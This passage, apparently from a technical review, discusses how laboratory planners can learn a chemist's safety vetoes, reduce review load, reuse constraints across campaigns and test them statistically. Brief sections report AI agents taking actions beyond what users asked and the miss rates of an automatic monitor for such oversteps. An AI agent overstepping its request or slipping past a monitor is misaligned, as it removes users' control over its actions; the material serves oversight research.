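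Repeating old proposals takes no preparation and shows whether the chemist still gives the same answers. The planner should choose some repeats near her limit and some far from it. A reversal at 111 °C, close to the limit, means little, but a reversal at 60 °C suggests one of her two answers was a slip. Repeats miss any error she makes every time, so they don't replace the tests.

### Asking less often

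Turan (2026) argues in *Oversight Has a Capacity* that more review can make a system less safe. The paper's simulation covers 125 actions by an AI agent, 83 of them dangerous. The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes on the first C cases, and after that the chance of catching a dangerous action drops by 2 percentage points per case until it reaches 20%. With C at 25, sending every action to the reviewer let 57% of the dangerous ones through. Sending only the 64% of actions that looked riskiest let 42% of the dangerous ones through, even though the remaining actions ran without review.

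Turan states that this follows from the assumed fatigue and isn't a finding about real people. The simulated reviewer also faces dangers in two out of three cases, far more often than a chemist would. In real campaigns too, reviewing obviously safe vials uses up attention that the doubtful ones need.

Yan's study shows that fewer questions don't guarantee better answers. One group of participants wrote rules in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something, and set each rule to "allow", "ask" or "never". This reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to about 11. But participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postpones the decision, as a chemist's rule "ask me about hot vials" would. About 60% of the actions that went beyond the request still happened, against about 40% for people who reviewed everything. People had been asked about and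 approved 133 of the 148 such actions that went through. The groups differed in several ways, so the smaller number of prompts may not have caused the higher rate.

An automatic filter can choose which proposals deserve a careful look. In Claude Code's check, the fast first stage wrongly flagged 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff and missed 6.6% of only 52 actions in which the agent had overstepped. A slower second stage, which re-examined the flagged actions, cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised the share of missed oversteps to 17%, according to Anthropic.

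For hazards, it would be better to keep the strict first stage and have the chemist do the second. If a filter for vials performed as well as that first stage, which nobody has shown, it would flag about 83 of the 980 safe proposals and 19 of the 20 hazardous ones. The chemist would then review about 102 proposals instead of 1,000, and nearly one in five would be hazardous instead of one in fifty. The filter would miss about 1.3 hazards, and the chemist would miss about 1.9 more if she caught 90% of those it flagged. That total of 3.2 is worse than the 2 she would miss by reviewing everything at full attention, but much better than the 8 she would miss if the volume of reviews lowered her detection rate to 60%.

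### A second reviewer

If two chemists each review every proposal, the laboratory has to decide what to do when they disagree. The table assumes that each chemist catches 90% of the hazards and wrongly rejects 10% of the safe vials, and that their mistakes are independent.

| Rule | Hazards missed, out of 20 | Safe vials stopped, out of 980 |
|---|---|---|
| One chemist decides | 2 | 98 |
| Either chemist can stop a run | 0.2 | 186 |
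| A run stops only if both veto it | 3.8 | 10 |

The planner can use different rules for deciding which vials to run and which vetoes to learn from. Either chemist's veto can stop a run, but only vetoes that both chemists agree on enter the classifier's training data as confirmed. About 62% of those are right, compared with 16% of one chemist's vetoes. Vetoes that only one chemist makes stay on hold until someone asks about them.

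The two chemists' misses probably aren't fully independent. If half of each chemist's misses come from a hazard that neither knows about, such as a bad batch of caps, the two together miss about 1 hazard in 20 instead of 1 in 100. A reviewer who sees the first answer may also just agree with it, so each should answer without seeing the other's. A laboratory that can't do two full reviews could reserve the second for vials near the limit and for any new solvent.

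### Reviewing in batches and answering only sometimes

If the chemist reviews a day's proposals together, she gets fewer interruptions and can compare the vials with each other. The comparison may mislead her when every vial in the batch is hot, because the least extreme one will look safe. Including the reference vial from just inside her limit would help here too.

A batch still holds up the laboratory until she answers. Kristiadi, Strieth-Kalthoff and colleagues (2024), in *How Useful is Intermittent, Asynchronous Expert Feedback for Bayesian Optimization?*, tested a planner that never waits. It runs its experiments in one process, while a second process collects the expert's comparisons whenever they arrive. A neural network learns her preferences from these with the Bradley–Terry model, and the planner picks the setting with the highest value of

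f(x) + γ r(x)

where f is a random draw from the surrogate model of the results, r is a random draw from the model of her preferences and γ is the weight on her opinion.

In the simulations, each step had a 10% chance of including expert feedback, given as three comparisons. A campaign of 100 experiments would therefore include about ten rounds of feedback, or 30 comparisons. On four mathematical test functions, feedback at this rate clearly improved the search when the surrogate model was a Gaussian process. When the surrogate was a neural network, feedback made the results worse on one function. Kristiadi and colleagues attribute this to keeping γ at 1 throughout, and suggest lowering it as results accumulate. Feedback also helped on three drug-discovery datasets, where it came from a model trained on the choices of Choung and colleagues' 35 chemists. Choosing pairs for comparison at random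 worked better than using a standard method for picking informative questions.

They also simulated an expert whose wishes conflicted with the objective. When she gave feedback 10% of the time, the search shifted towards what she wanted, and at 25% it shifted more strongly. The planner treats all such feedback as advice, which is appropriate only for opinions about yield. Where hazards are concerned, a planner that doesn't wait for her answers must use only vials she has already cleared, and she can answer questions about new ones when she has time.

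### Screening raw data with a second model

People can also help by checking results after a run, which raises no safety problem because the experiment is over. *Active oversight and quality control in standard Bayesian optimization for autonomous experiments* (Harris, Vasudevan and Liu, 2024) addresses a fault in how planners process their data. Many instruments produce a whole spectrum, which a short program reduces to one number, such as the position of the highest peak. If the spectrum is noisy or has an unexpected second peak, the number is misleading, and so is what the planner learns from it.

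Their method uses two Gaussian processes. One models the quantity of interest, as usual. The other predicts the quality of the raw spectrum at untried settings, and the planner avoids settings where that quality is too low. In the automatic version, quality means similarity to a reference spectrum. In a simulation with heavy noise in the top 30% of the range, the second model learned to keep the planner out of the noisy part, while an ordinary planner kept sampling there.

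The version with a person is for faults that nobody anticipated. After every nine experiments, the expert scores the resulting spectra from 1 to 10, and the planner then avoids settings with a predicted score of 3 or less. In a simulation, the researchers distorted the spectra between 0.3 and 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. After 50 experiments and about five scoring sessions, the second model placed the distorted range at 0.3 to 0.59.

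Harris and colleagues then used data from real thin films of tungsten diselenide, grown with four adjustable settings. They ranked 108 spectra from an earlier campaign by quality and simulated new campaigns of 200 experiments on a model fitted to the old results, with no new films or live scoring. The aim was to map how the settings affect film quality, not to find the best film. With the human scores, the map became accurate within about 50 experiments. Choosing experiments at random did worse, and with an ordinary planner that always picked the most uncertain settings, the map barely improved over all 200 experiments.

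In an earlier system for a scanning probe microscope, a person votes on some of the measured spectra to define a target, and the software then searches by itself for places on the sample that give similar spectra. *A dynamic Bayesian optimized active recommender system for curiosity-driven Human-in-the-loop automated experiments* (2023) reports that this worked on the instrument in real time. The person does most of their work at the start, when their attention is fresh.

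A quality score must stay separate from a veto, just as a broken detector must not count as a rejection. Low scores can also steer the planner away from discoveries. In examples from Harris and colleagues, the extra peaks that the program handles poorly come from real physical effects, so an expert who gives every odd spectrum a low score could keep the planner from returning to the part of the range that deserves another look.

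## Reusing learned constraints in a new campaign

By the end of a campaign, the planner has the vial rule, the labels it was learned from and the chemist's reasons. The next campaign may involve a different product, solvent, oven or chemist. Starting from nothing would make the chemist repeat earlier vetoes, but if the planner copies the old rule unchanged, it may run a vial that bursts because the old limit was for another solvent.

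Starting again sometimes loses little. If the planner knows the form of the vial rule, it can recover both limits with 14 well-chosen questions. The old campaign is more valuable for what those questions can't supply, such as the form of the rule, a hazard that came up only once, or the knowledge of a chemist who has since left.

### Five kinds of change

| What changes | Example | Does the vial rule carry over? | What to do |
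|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | Purity instead of yield | Yes, because a vial bursts at the same pressure whatever she measures | Keep the rule and drop her advice about yield |
| Equipment | Thicker glass, or an oven that cools slowly | Only in part | Ask which piece of equipment each limit depends on |
| Materials | A more volatile solvent | The form probably does, but 110 °C does not | Recalculate the limit, then ask her about vials on both sides of it |
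| Expert | A colleague takes over | The danger is the same, but 110 °C may include her own margin | Keep the stricter limit until the two have compared reasons |
| Site | A partner laboratory | Only as a draft | Have a local expert confirm each rule |

A new objective does not change the danger, but it can move the search to vials the old campaign never covered. For example, if half-empty vials give the best purity, a rule learned only from fuller vials may be wrong for them.

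When a colleague takes over from the chemist, the planner has to separate facts from personal standards. If a pressure test set the 110 °C limit, the colleague has no reason to change it, but if the chemist just prefers a wide margin, the colleague might accept 115 °C. Averaging the two limits would give 112.5 °C, which neither of them had a reason to choose.

A new site can change everything else at once, as well as what the numbers mean. For example, "110 °C" may be the temperature of the heating block at one laboratory and the temperature of the liquid at another.

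### Storing the cause instead of the number

The chemist is concerned about pressure, and temperature is only a convenient way to express it for one solvent. Suppose that solvent was water. The table compares water with two other solvents, using standard vapour-pressure formulas.

| Solvent | Vapour pressure at 110 °C | Temperature at which it reaches 1.4 bar |
|---|---|---|
| Water | 1.4 bar | 110 °C |
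| Tetrahydrofuran | 3.5 bar | 77 °C |
| Toluene | 1.0 bar | 123 °C |

A planner that kept the 110 °C limit would allow full vials of tetrahydrofuran at 2.5 times the vapour pressure she had accepted, and would needlessly forbid full vials of toluene between 110 and 123 °C. A vapour pressure limit of 1.4 bar avoids both errors, but trapped air and the expanding liquid add to the total pressure, so the 60% limit may also need to change.

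To apply a pressure limit, the planner must predict the pressure in a vial that nobody has heated. It can look up the solvent's vapour pressure, but not how much gas an unfamiliar reaction will give off. The limit also does not cover other hazards. Tetrahydrofuran, for example, can form explosive peroxides in storage, which the planner could not have learned from vetoes of experiments with water.

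The new campaign can test whether pressure was the right explanation. The planner predicts a limit of 77 °C for tetrahydrofuran, so it queries the chemist about full vials at 75 and 79 °C. If she accepts only the cooler one, her answers support the pressure explanation. If she rejects both, she has another concern, and the planner should prompt her to state it.

### Constraints and penalties

How the planner stores a rule also affects whether it still follows that rule in a new campaign. Suppose it stores the vial rule as a penalty of 30 percentage points of yield. In the old campaign, the best allowed vial gives 67% and the best forbidden one would give 80%. The penalty lowers the forbidden vial's score to 50%, so the planner follows the rule. With a new catalyst, the best allowed vial gives 60% and the best forbidden one would give 95%. The penalty lowers the forbidden vial's score only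 to 65%, so the planner proposes it.

*A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) and *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) both argue that, in software that learns from demonstrations, a constraint rules out a behaviour in a new environment regardless of the other rewards there, while a penalty's effect depends on those rewards.

Lindner and colleagues measured the difference in the driving simulation they used for ACOL, their method for choosing questions about a constraint. The car had to hold a target speed and obey rules such as staying on the street and keeping away from other cars. Each rule had a weight, and the weighted total of violations could not exceed 1. The penalty version instead subtracted λ times that total from the reward, where λ is a number someone has to choose.

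The researchers then changed the goal or the road.

| Change | Rules as a penalty | Rules as a constraint |
|---|---|---|
| The car must pull over to the right | With the old λ, the penalty is too strong and the car fails to pull over | The car pulls over safely |
| Three vehicles block the road | The car tries to drive between them to keep up its speed | The car stops before it reaches them |

Each scenario needed its own value of λ. Even with the smallest λ that kept the car within the rules, the car earned less reward than it did with the constraint, which needed no tuning.

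This comparison supports storing hazards as constraints, but it is weaker evidence that learned constraints carry over, because it used the rules' true weights rather than weights ACOL had learned from feedback. It also took place in a simulator with known features, such as the distance to the nearest car. A constraint with wrong weights or a missing important feature would carry its errors to the new road.

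*Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (2024) reuses a learned constraint. A robot learned from demonstrations to avoid four cups, then applied that constraint with new starting points and targets. The cups stayed in place, so this corresponds to a new objective in the laboratory, the easiest of the five changes.

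### When the equipment is part of the rule

A constraint learned with one oven may not fit a new one, even if the chemist's reason for it is the same. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) examines what software learns when it infers a constraint from safe demonstrations. A driver who wants to avoid a tree also avoids every position from which the car could no longer miss it. Because the demonstrations never include those positions, the software learns to forbid them all. The size of this forbidden region depends on how well the car steers and brakes.

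They prove this under idealised assumptions and illustrate it with two simulated cars and a round obstacle. The agile car could turn and change speed about twice as strongly as the sluggish one. From about 200 demonstrations per car, the software learned a visibly larger forbidden region for the sluggish car, although the obstacle was the same. That constraint would keep the agile car farther from the obstacle than necessary. The agile car's constraint is little more than the obstacle itself, so it works for the sluggish car only if the software plans ahead using the sluggish car's own steering and braking.

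A planner that only checks settings against a rule does not plan ahead for what could go wrong. Suppose the chemist accepts 110 °C because the old oven can cool a vial in two minutes, which would let her stop a reaction that began to run away. If the new oven takes an hour to cool, the same setting may be dangerous. The planner should therefore record how fast the oven cools, even though nobody sets the cooling rate.

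Qadri and colleagues suggest learning the constraint on several systems and keeping only what all the learned constraints forbid, which should approximate the obstacle itself, but they did not test this. For ovens, this could help identify the cause of the danger. But the resulting rule allows more than any single oven's rule, so it should not serve as the limit for a new oven.

### Learning a reusable rule from a few corrections

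The most detailed recent test of reuse comes from robotics. *OOPSIERECOVER* (Bahety, Peri and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that turns a few corrections into rules for new situations. A large neural network converts camera images and a written instruction into the robot's movements. The method leaves this network unchanged and adds rules that steer its choices, building each rule in six steps.

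1. When the robot is about to fail, a person takes over, shows a better movement and explains the problem in ordinary language, for example "keep the mug upright when placing it on the plate". The person also gives the correction a type.
2. A model that can interpret images and text picks out the objects involved, and software tracks their positions in three dimensions.
3. The model writes a candidate rule as a short program. It has a gate, which is 1 when the rule applies and 0 otherwise, and a cost, which measures how badly the robot is breaking it.
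4. The software finds the lowest score (gate times cost) that occurred while the gate was on, just before any takeover of that type. This becomes the threshold above which the rule takes effect.
5. It checks the rule against every correction of that type. The average score must be higher before the takeover than during the person's movement and, if the robot carried on afterwards, than during that stretch too. The score must also exceed the threshold at least once before the takeover.
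6. If any correction fails a check, the model revises the gate, the cost or both, and the software repeats the checks.

In a new scene, the model finds the same objects again. If the score passes the threshold, the software predicts where several possible movements would put them and chooses the movement with the lowest total of

gate × (correction cost + λ × task cost)

where the task cost keeps the robot working towards its goal. The gate keeps each rule local. A rule about keeping the mug clear of the coffee machine, for example, matters only while the robot is putting the mug in place, so it doesn't affect the rest of the task.

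| Test | Corrections | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Three tasks on a real robot | 3 to 6 per task | Completed 61.0% of the stages, against 35.1% for the next-best method |
| Three simulated kitchen tasks, with objects moved or in unseen kitchens | 5 to 8 per task | Clearly better than all four alternatives |
| Simulated coffee-mug task, 25 new arrangements | 8 | 84% success |
| Simulated robot steered towards a steam handle, 10 new scenes | 1 | Prevented the collision every time |

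The paper's introduction gives 5 to 8 corrections for the real tasks as well. One alternative, retraining the network on the same corrections, raised success in the simulated tasks by 40% when the objects were exactly where they had been during the corrections, but the gain didn't carry over once the objects had moved. The corrected movements depended on the old positions, while the rules referred to the objects themselves. On the real robot, with objects moved within the same scene, the new method's advantage over the uncorrected network was not statistically clear.

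The steam-handle result is impressive for a rule learned from one correction. But ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate as low as 74%, at 95% confidence. The operator also drove the robot towards the handle in every trial, so the test could not measure how often the rule would interfere with a safe movement.

### What a laboratory version would need

In a laboratory, each veto would come with its reason code, the chemist's own words and the full settings. A language model could generate several candidate rules, and the software would check each one against every recorded answer. Here are four answers and three candidate rules.

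| Vial | Her answer | "Nothing above 110 °C" | "Nothing over 60% full above 110 °C" | "Nothing over 60% full above 1.4 bar of solvent vapour" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water, 130 °C, 80% full | Reject | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Water, 105 °C, 80% full | Accept | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Water, 130 °C, 40% full | Accept | Wrongly forbids it | Correct | Correct |
| Tetrahydrofuran, 90 °C, 80% full | Reject | Wrongly allows it | Wrongly allows it | Correct |

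Only the third rule fits all four answers. Its gate is "over 60% full", and when that condition holds, the planner must avoid exceeding the pressure limit. The tetrahydrofuran vial is the only evidence that distinguishes the second rule from the third, so a laboratory that has used only one solvent can test the rule's form but not its explanation.

Some parts of the robot method would have to change. Bahety and colleagues note that their rules, which describe positions in space, don't explicitly cover contact forces or unobservable physical properties. The pressure in a vial is one such property, so the laboratory would have to calculate or measure it.

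The checks would also have to be stricter. The threshold is the lowest score before a takeover, so almost any rule whose score varies at all will exceed it at some point. Neither check tests the rule against a large set of safe runs, so a rule could pass both and still forbid many allowed experiments. In a laboratory, the experiments the chemist has accepted provide such a set. If a rule still fails after the permitted number of revisions, the robot method keeps the last version. A planner should instead discard the rule, keep enforcing the individual vetoes and ask the chemist.

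The robot also always chooses a movement, even if every option is bad. A planner must be able to reject every candidate vial and run nothing.

### Sharing data between campaigns

A planner can also carry over the measurements or labels themselves and let a statistical model decide how much they count. The usual tool is a multi-task Gaussian process, a single model that covers several campaigns. In its simplest form, the kernel between setting x in campaign i and setting x′ in campaign j is

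ρᵢⱼ k(x, x′)

where ρ is 1 within a campaign and expresses how strongly two different campaigns resemble each other. At 0 the model ignores the old data, and at 1 it treats the old data as new.

Suppose the planner is estimating the pressure margin of one vial. Before any data, its estimate has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 bar. If the old campaign measured a margin of exactly 1 bar at these settings, the estimate for the new campaign has mean ρ and variance 1 − ρ².

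| ρ | Expected margin | Standard deviation | Chance that the pressure exceeds the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 bar | 0.87 bar | 28% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 bar | 0.44 bar | 2% |
| 0.99 | 0.99 bar | 0.14 bar | practically zero |

If the planner assumes ρ is 0.9 but the true value is 0.5, it estimates a 2% risk when the actual risk is 28%. Estimating ρ accurately takes more data than a new campaign has at the start. If twelve vials measured in both campaigns show a correlation of 0.9, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.67 to 0.97. At 0.67, the actual risk is 18%.

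*Global Safe Sequential Learning via Efficient Knowledge Transfer* (2024) uses a model of this kind for cautious exploration. In its example, the safe settings form two separate regions, and SafeOpt could not cross the dangerous gap between them. Data from an earlier task can make the planner confident that the far region is safe. This could keep a campaign from missing its best result, but it also lets the planner run experiments where nobody has checked the new system, so a wrong ρ does the most damage there.

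That method carries over safety measurements. The same kernel would work in the classifier that learns from vetoes, but yes-or-no labels provide less information about ρ than measurements do. If the chemist accepts the first 15 vials of a new campaign and the old rule would have allowed all of them, the planner has very little evidence about whether the old limits still hold.

### When old data help and when they harm

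Data from old campaigns can make a search slower than it would be without them, a problem called negative transfer. *An Empirical Study on Ensemble-Based Transfer Learning Bayesian Optimisation* (2026) says the term has no rigorous definition, but suggests applying it when the planner does worse than it would with data from the current task alone. One defence is to fit a separate surrogate model to each old campaign and combine their predictions, giving more weight to the models that rank the new results correctly.

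This safeguard is sensible for yield, because a misleading old model loses influence as results come in, but it is riskier for hazards, because the result that shows the old model is wrong might be a burst vial.

Some of the best recent evidence from chemistry concerns metal–organic frameworks, porous crystals built from metal units joined by organic linkers. In *ActMOF*, Sheng, Liang and colleagues (2026) started with 95 syntheses of one aluminium framework, 28 of which had given no product. They fitted a Gaussian process to these results and used it as the starting point for six related frameworks. A second Gaussian process learned how each new framework differed from the original. The planner could vary five settings, including temperature, time and the amount of metal, and had 12 experiments per framework. It used the old data to choose the first three experiments for each.

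All six campaigns produced crystals. For one of the harder frameworks, which contains more than one kind of linker, the old campaign was a good guide to the region where the best conditions would be found. They lay within the range that ranked in the top 1% in the old data, but not at any of the old optima.

This doesn't show how many experiments the old data saved, because a planner without that data might also have found crystals within 12 tries. In simulations by Sheng and colleagues, every run that started from the old data reached the top 1% immediately, but those simulations were of the original framework, which the old data came from. The six new frameworks also kept the same aluminium unit and changed only the linkers, and a bad proposal led only to a failed synthesis.

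Variety in the old data seems to help. *Bayesian Optimization for General Reaction Conditions* (2025) used four published sets of reactions, each with several starting materials tested under up to 96 conditions. Conditions chosen for several starting materials generally worked better on new starting materials than conditions chosen for just one. For some reactions, one starting material was enough, possibly because the catalyst largely determined the result. By the same reasoning, a vial rule that has held for three solvents deserves more trust with a fourth than a rule learned from water alone.

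Meta-learning goes further by training a model on many earlier tasks so that it can adapt to a new one from a few results. *Human-in-the-Loop Meta Bayesian Optimization for Fusion Energy and Scientific Applications* tests a fusion planner of this kind. Starting from one result, the planner found the best laser settings after 4 experiments, while the other methods needed 9. All of these experiments were simulated, and the earlier and new tasks used the same simulator with different physics. The planner reused earlier results but not human judgement, and two physicists supplied 100 new comparisons, which took about an hour. Most laboratories don't have enough past campaigns to train such a model on vetoes.

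A limited search found no study that tests whether constraints learned from laboratory vetoes carry over to a new campaign. The evidence comes from robots, simulated cars and the reuse of measured results, so any claim about reusing constraints learned from vetoes is an extrapolation.

### A procedure for storing and reusing rules

At the end of a campaign, the team should store each rule with its reason and the conditions under which it held. For the vial rule, the record might look like this.

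| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Rule | Nothing over 60% full above 1.4 bar of solvent vapour |
| In the original settings | 110 °C with water |
| Reason and its source | The vial may burst; chemist A's explanation |
| Conditions | Water, vial type and batch, oven and its cooling time, site |
| Range the answers covered | 25 to 150 °C, 10 to 90% full, runs of 4 to 18 hours |
| Needs review if | The vials, solvent or oven change, or the reaction gives off gas |
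| Next review | A fixed date |

A learned rule should be stored with the labels and the chemist's own words, because a later campaign may show that the rule summarized them poorly.

The laboratory can test how well a rule carries over by learning it from all but one past campaign, testing it on the campaign left out, and repeating this for each campaign. Holding out random labels would be too easy a test, because labels from the same campaign share a solvent, an oven and usually a chemist. A temperature limit learned from campaigns in water would pass that test but fail on a held-out campaign in tetrahydrofuran. With few campaigns, the result remains uncertain. If a rule passes on all four of a laboratory's past campaigns, it could still fail in up to 53% of similar future campaigns, at 95% confidence.

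When a new campaign starts, the planner should keep every old prohibition until someone reviews it, because a needless prohibition only delays a good experiment, but it should treat old permissions as weak evidence. Suppose the chemist accepted 20 vials of one kind in the old campaign and rejected none. With a Beta(1, 1) prior on the chance of a veto, counting those acceptances in full gives Beta(1, 21), and she would have to reject 20 such vials in a row before the planner's estimate reached 50%. If each old acceptance counts as a tenth of a new one, the planner starts from Beta(1, 3), and two rejections are enough. This discount suits a classifier's estimates, but no discounted estimate should override a hard rule.

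The planner then asks the chemist about a few hypothetical vials. For water, four questions check the vial rule: 108 and 112 °C at 80% full, and 58% and 62% full at 130 °C. If she accepts the first of each pair and rejects the second, her answers confirm the old limits to within a few degrees and percentage points. Otherwise, the planner goes back to halving the range. For a new solvent, it asks about the recalculated limits instead.

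Finally, each rule needs a review date even if the record hasn't changed, because some changes, such as vials weakening with reuse or thermometers drifting, go unrecorded. If such a change happens at random about once every two years, the chance that it has already happened is 5% after five weeks and 22% after six months. Repeating four questions every month takes little effort, though a measurement would be better for changes that the chemist can't see.

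When a rule's review date passes, the planner should hold any experiment the rule covers, including those the rule used to allow, until someone confirms the rule. The planner must not treat an expired rule as permission to run an experiment.

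## Testing a learned constraint and deciding when approval can stop

While the chemist reviews every proposal, a mistake in the learned rule usually does little harm, because she can still veto a vial that the rule wrongly allows. If the rule approves vials in her place, nobody catches the mistake before the vial goes into the oven. The team should therefore first test the rule on vials it was not trained on.

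### Counting the two kinds of error separately

Suppose again that 20 of 1,000 proposals are hazardous. The table compares two useless rules with a learned rule that misclassifies 5% of hazardous proposals and 5% of safe ones.

| Rule | Hazardous vials allowed, out of 20 | Safe vials forbidden, out of 980 | Overall accuracy | Hazardous share of the vials it allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow everything | 20 | 0 | 98% | 2% |
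| Learned rule | 1 | 49 | 95% | 0.1% |
| Forbid everything | 0 | 980 | 2% | none allowed |

The learned rule is 95% accurate and misses one hazard, whereas allowing everything is 98% accurate but misses every hazard. Forbidding everything would prevent all false permissions but also end the campaign, so the team has to count false prohibitions too.

The learned rule allows 5% of the hazardous vials, but only 0.1% of the vials it allows are hazardous. The 0.1% depends on how often the planner proposes hazardous vials. If a new catalyst leads the planner to propose hotter vials and 200 of the next 1,000 proposals are hazardous, the same rule allows 10 of them, and the hazardous share of the vials it allows rises to 1.3%.

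Chen and colleagues recommend reporting how often a planner violates constraints and measuring how much its performance drops when conditions drift. The violation rate counts only experiments that the rule wrongly allowed and the planner chose to run. A planner that never heats a vial above 60 °C would have a violation rate of zero no matter how bad its rule was.

To find false prohibitions, the team has to show the chemist a random sample of the vials that the rule forbids. The rule "nothing above 110 °C" forbids every vial that the true vial rule forbids, so checking the vials it allows would reveal no errors. But the chemist would run 62.5% of the vials it forbids, so a random sample of ten forbidden vials would almost certainly include several false prohibitions.

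### What 300 permissions without a hazard show

False permissions are harder to measure because a good rule makes them rare. Suppose the chemist checks n vials, drawn at random from those the rule allows, and finds no hazard. If a share p of all permissions were hazardous, the chance of such a clean sample would be (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest p that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

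p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

This approximation is the rule of three, which medical researchers use for side effects that nobody had in a trial. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. With 300 clean permissions, it puts the hazard rate below about 1%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* derives the exact formula, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the approximation for samples of more than 30.

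A hazard rate of 1% could still mean 10 hazardous vials in 1,000 permissions. In the earlier example, where a burst vial stopped work for 400 hours, the cut-off was 0.9975, or a hazard rate of 0.25%. Showing that the rate is below 0.25% takes about 1,200 clean permissions. That rate is an average, so a few vials near the edge could still be much more dangerous than the rest.

If the check turns up a hazard, the team should correct the rule and draw a new sample. It can't remove the hazardous vial and count the other 299 as clean, because it has now fitted the rule to that sample.

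At a minute per vial, 300 checks take five hours. The chemist could review every proposal in a campaign of 100 in less time, so for a single short campaign it makes more sense to have her keep approving each one. Testing the rule becomes worthwhile if the laboratory will use it in many campaigns or wants to run experiments while she is away.

### Why past approvals are not a random sample

Even if a laboratory already has 300 approved proposals that ran without an accident, they don't support the 1% figure. The chemist removed the vials she considered hazardous, so a list of her approvals contains no vetoes however bad the rule is. The team could instead count every reviewed proposal that the rule would have allowed, including those she vetoed. But the planner picked those proposals for their predicted yield, so they leave much of the range untested, and the rule may fit them well because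 it was learned from them.

Drug safety has a similar problem. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance advises against estimating how common a side effect is from voluntary reports.

Even a random sample can mislead if it isn't drawn from the vials the planner proposes. Suppose the chemist's limit for vials over 60% full is 110 °C, but the learned rule allows them up to 112 °C. Only 0.7% of all the settings the rule allows are forbidden by the chemist. But if the yield rises with temperature, the planner will keep proposing vials over 60% full at 112 °C, all of which break the chemist's limit.

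The sample should therefore come from the vials that the planner would run without her. The team can simulate several campaigns with the surrogate model, use the rule to approve proposals, and draw a few approved vials at random from each. A separate sample from the whole allowed region covers places where the planner might search later.

### When the auditor misses some hazards

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* also says that researchers who report no side effects need to consider how thoroughly they looked. If the person checking the vials notices only a share s of the hazardous ones, each randomly chosen permission has a p × s chance of revealing a hazard, so the limit on p becomes 3/(n × s).

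| Permissions checked, no hazard found | Auditor notices every hazard | Notices 90% | Notices 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 3.3% | 5% |
| 300 | 1% | 1.1% | 1.7% |
| 1,200 | 0.25% | 0.28% | 0.42% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.11% | 0.17% |

The team can estimate s with test vials it knows are dangerous. If the chemist catches 18 of 20, her true rate could be as low as 72%, at 95% confidence. Using 72% for s puts the limit for 300 clean permissions at 1.4%. Since the estimate of s and the sample of permissions could each be off, the combined confidence is only guaranteed to be at least 90%.

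Automatic monitors are imperfect too. *Chemist Eye* (2026) describes a system that uses a model that processes images and text to watch a laboratory that has three mobile robots. Its performance in spotting possible hazards reached 88%.

For a hazard that the auditor doesn't know about, s is zero and the formula gives no limit at all.

### Where the correct answers come from

| Source | What agreement with the rule shows | What it can miss |
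|---|---|---|
| The same chemist again | The rule matches her judgement | Anything she is wrong about |
| An independent panel | The limit is not just one person's habit | Mistakes that most chemists share |
| A physical calculation | The limit fits the supposed cause | Causes missing from the formula, such as gas from the reaction |
| A harmless small-scale test | The predicted effect really occurs | Effects that appear only at full scale |

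A rough calculation for the vials shows why the team should use more than one source. It assumes that the vials contain only water and air, and that the air is at 1 bar when the chemist seals them at 25 °C. Heating adds steam, and the expanding water compresses the air. The total pressure is about 6.4 bar in a vial 60% full at 150 °C, which her rule allows, and about 3.1 bar in a vial 65% full at 115 °C, which it forbids.

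Pressure alone cannot justify both answers. She may be too lenient at 150 °C or too strict at 115 °C, or she may have another reason, such as that a fuller vial would spray more hot liquid if it broke. Asking her again would not show which is true, because she would give the same two answers.

*Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* combined a panel with a physical test to check a different kind of claim, the identity of a reaction product. Three organic chemists independently reviewed the software agent's identification and found it plausible. In the physical test that followed, the product's signal matched that of a pure sample of the compound.

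Small-scale tests can miss hazards that depend on heat. A small sample loses heat faster than a large one, so a reaction that stays under control in a tiny well may run away in a bigger vessel. For these hazards, the team also needs a calculation or a shielded test at the real size.

### Simulated experts

Chemists' time is scarce, so published evaluations often use a simulated expert. The software commonly generates this expert's answers from the objective, for example by accepting experiments with a high true yield and adding random errors. In Stricker and colleagues' tests, one simulated user knew the true results and always picked the best candidate.

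This design can show that a planner uses advice about yield well, but not that it can learn a constraint. Suppose a full vial at 140 °C would survive and give a yield of 80%. A simulated expert who accepts every yield above 60% would accept this experiment, while the real chemist would veto it. A planner that ignored the expert and predicted yield accurately would also score well in this test.

A better simulation keeps the rule separate from the objective, here the yield, as Lindner and colleagues did in their driving tests. For the vials, the simulated chemist would apply the limits of 110 °C and 60%, and the highest yield would lie inside the forbidden block so that the rule conflicts with maximizing yield. The simulation should also include vetoes for scheduling reasons, a few mistakes that the chemist repeats every time, and a change of solvent halfway through. The results should give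 both error rates as well as the best yield.

Real answers from a person would be better still. A team could have a chemist label several hundred random vials once, then test many planners against her answers. The Toronto team did something similar with measurements. After the agent had tested every well on a plate, the researchers ran 23 simulated campaigns in which the software returned the stored result for whichever well the agent chose.

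A simulation cannot show that a laboratory is safe. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* classifies simulations as "enabling" results, separate from results demonstrated in a physical workflow. *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) states that digital case studies are not evidence of safe autonomy in a wet laboratory.

### A rule that the chemist can confirm or refuse

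A trained classifier gives a probability for every setting, and nobody can check thousands of them by reading. The team can turn these probabilities into a short rule in four steps.

1. Have the classifier accept or reject several thousand random settings.
2. Find a short rule, made of a few limits joined by "and" or "or", that gives nearly the same answers.
3. Count the disagreements, keeping settings that only the short rule allows separate from those that only the classifier allows.
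4. Show the chemist the rule, with example vials on both sides of each limit.

For the vials, this might produce "nothing over 63% full above 108 °C". The chemist would probably change the numbers to 60% and 110 °C, the limits she has in mind.

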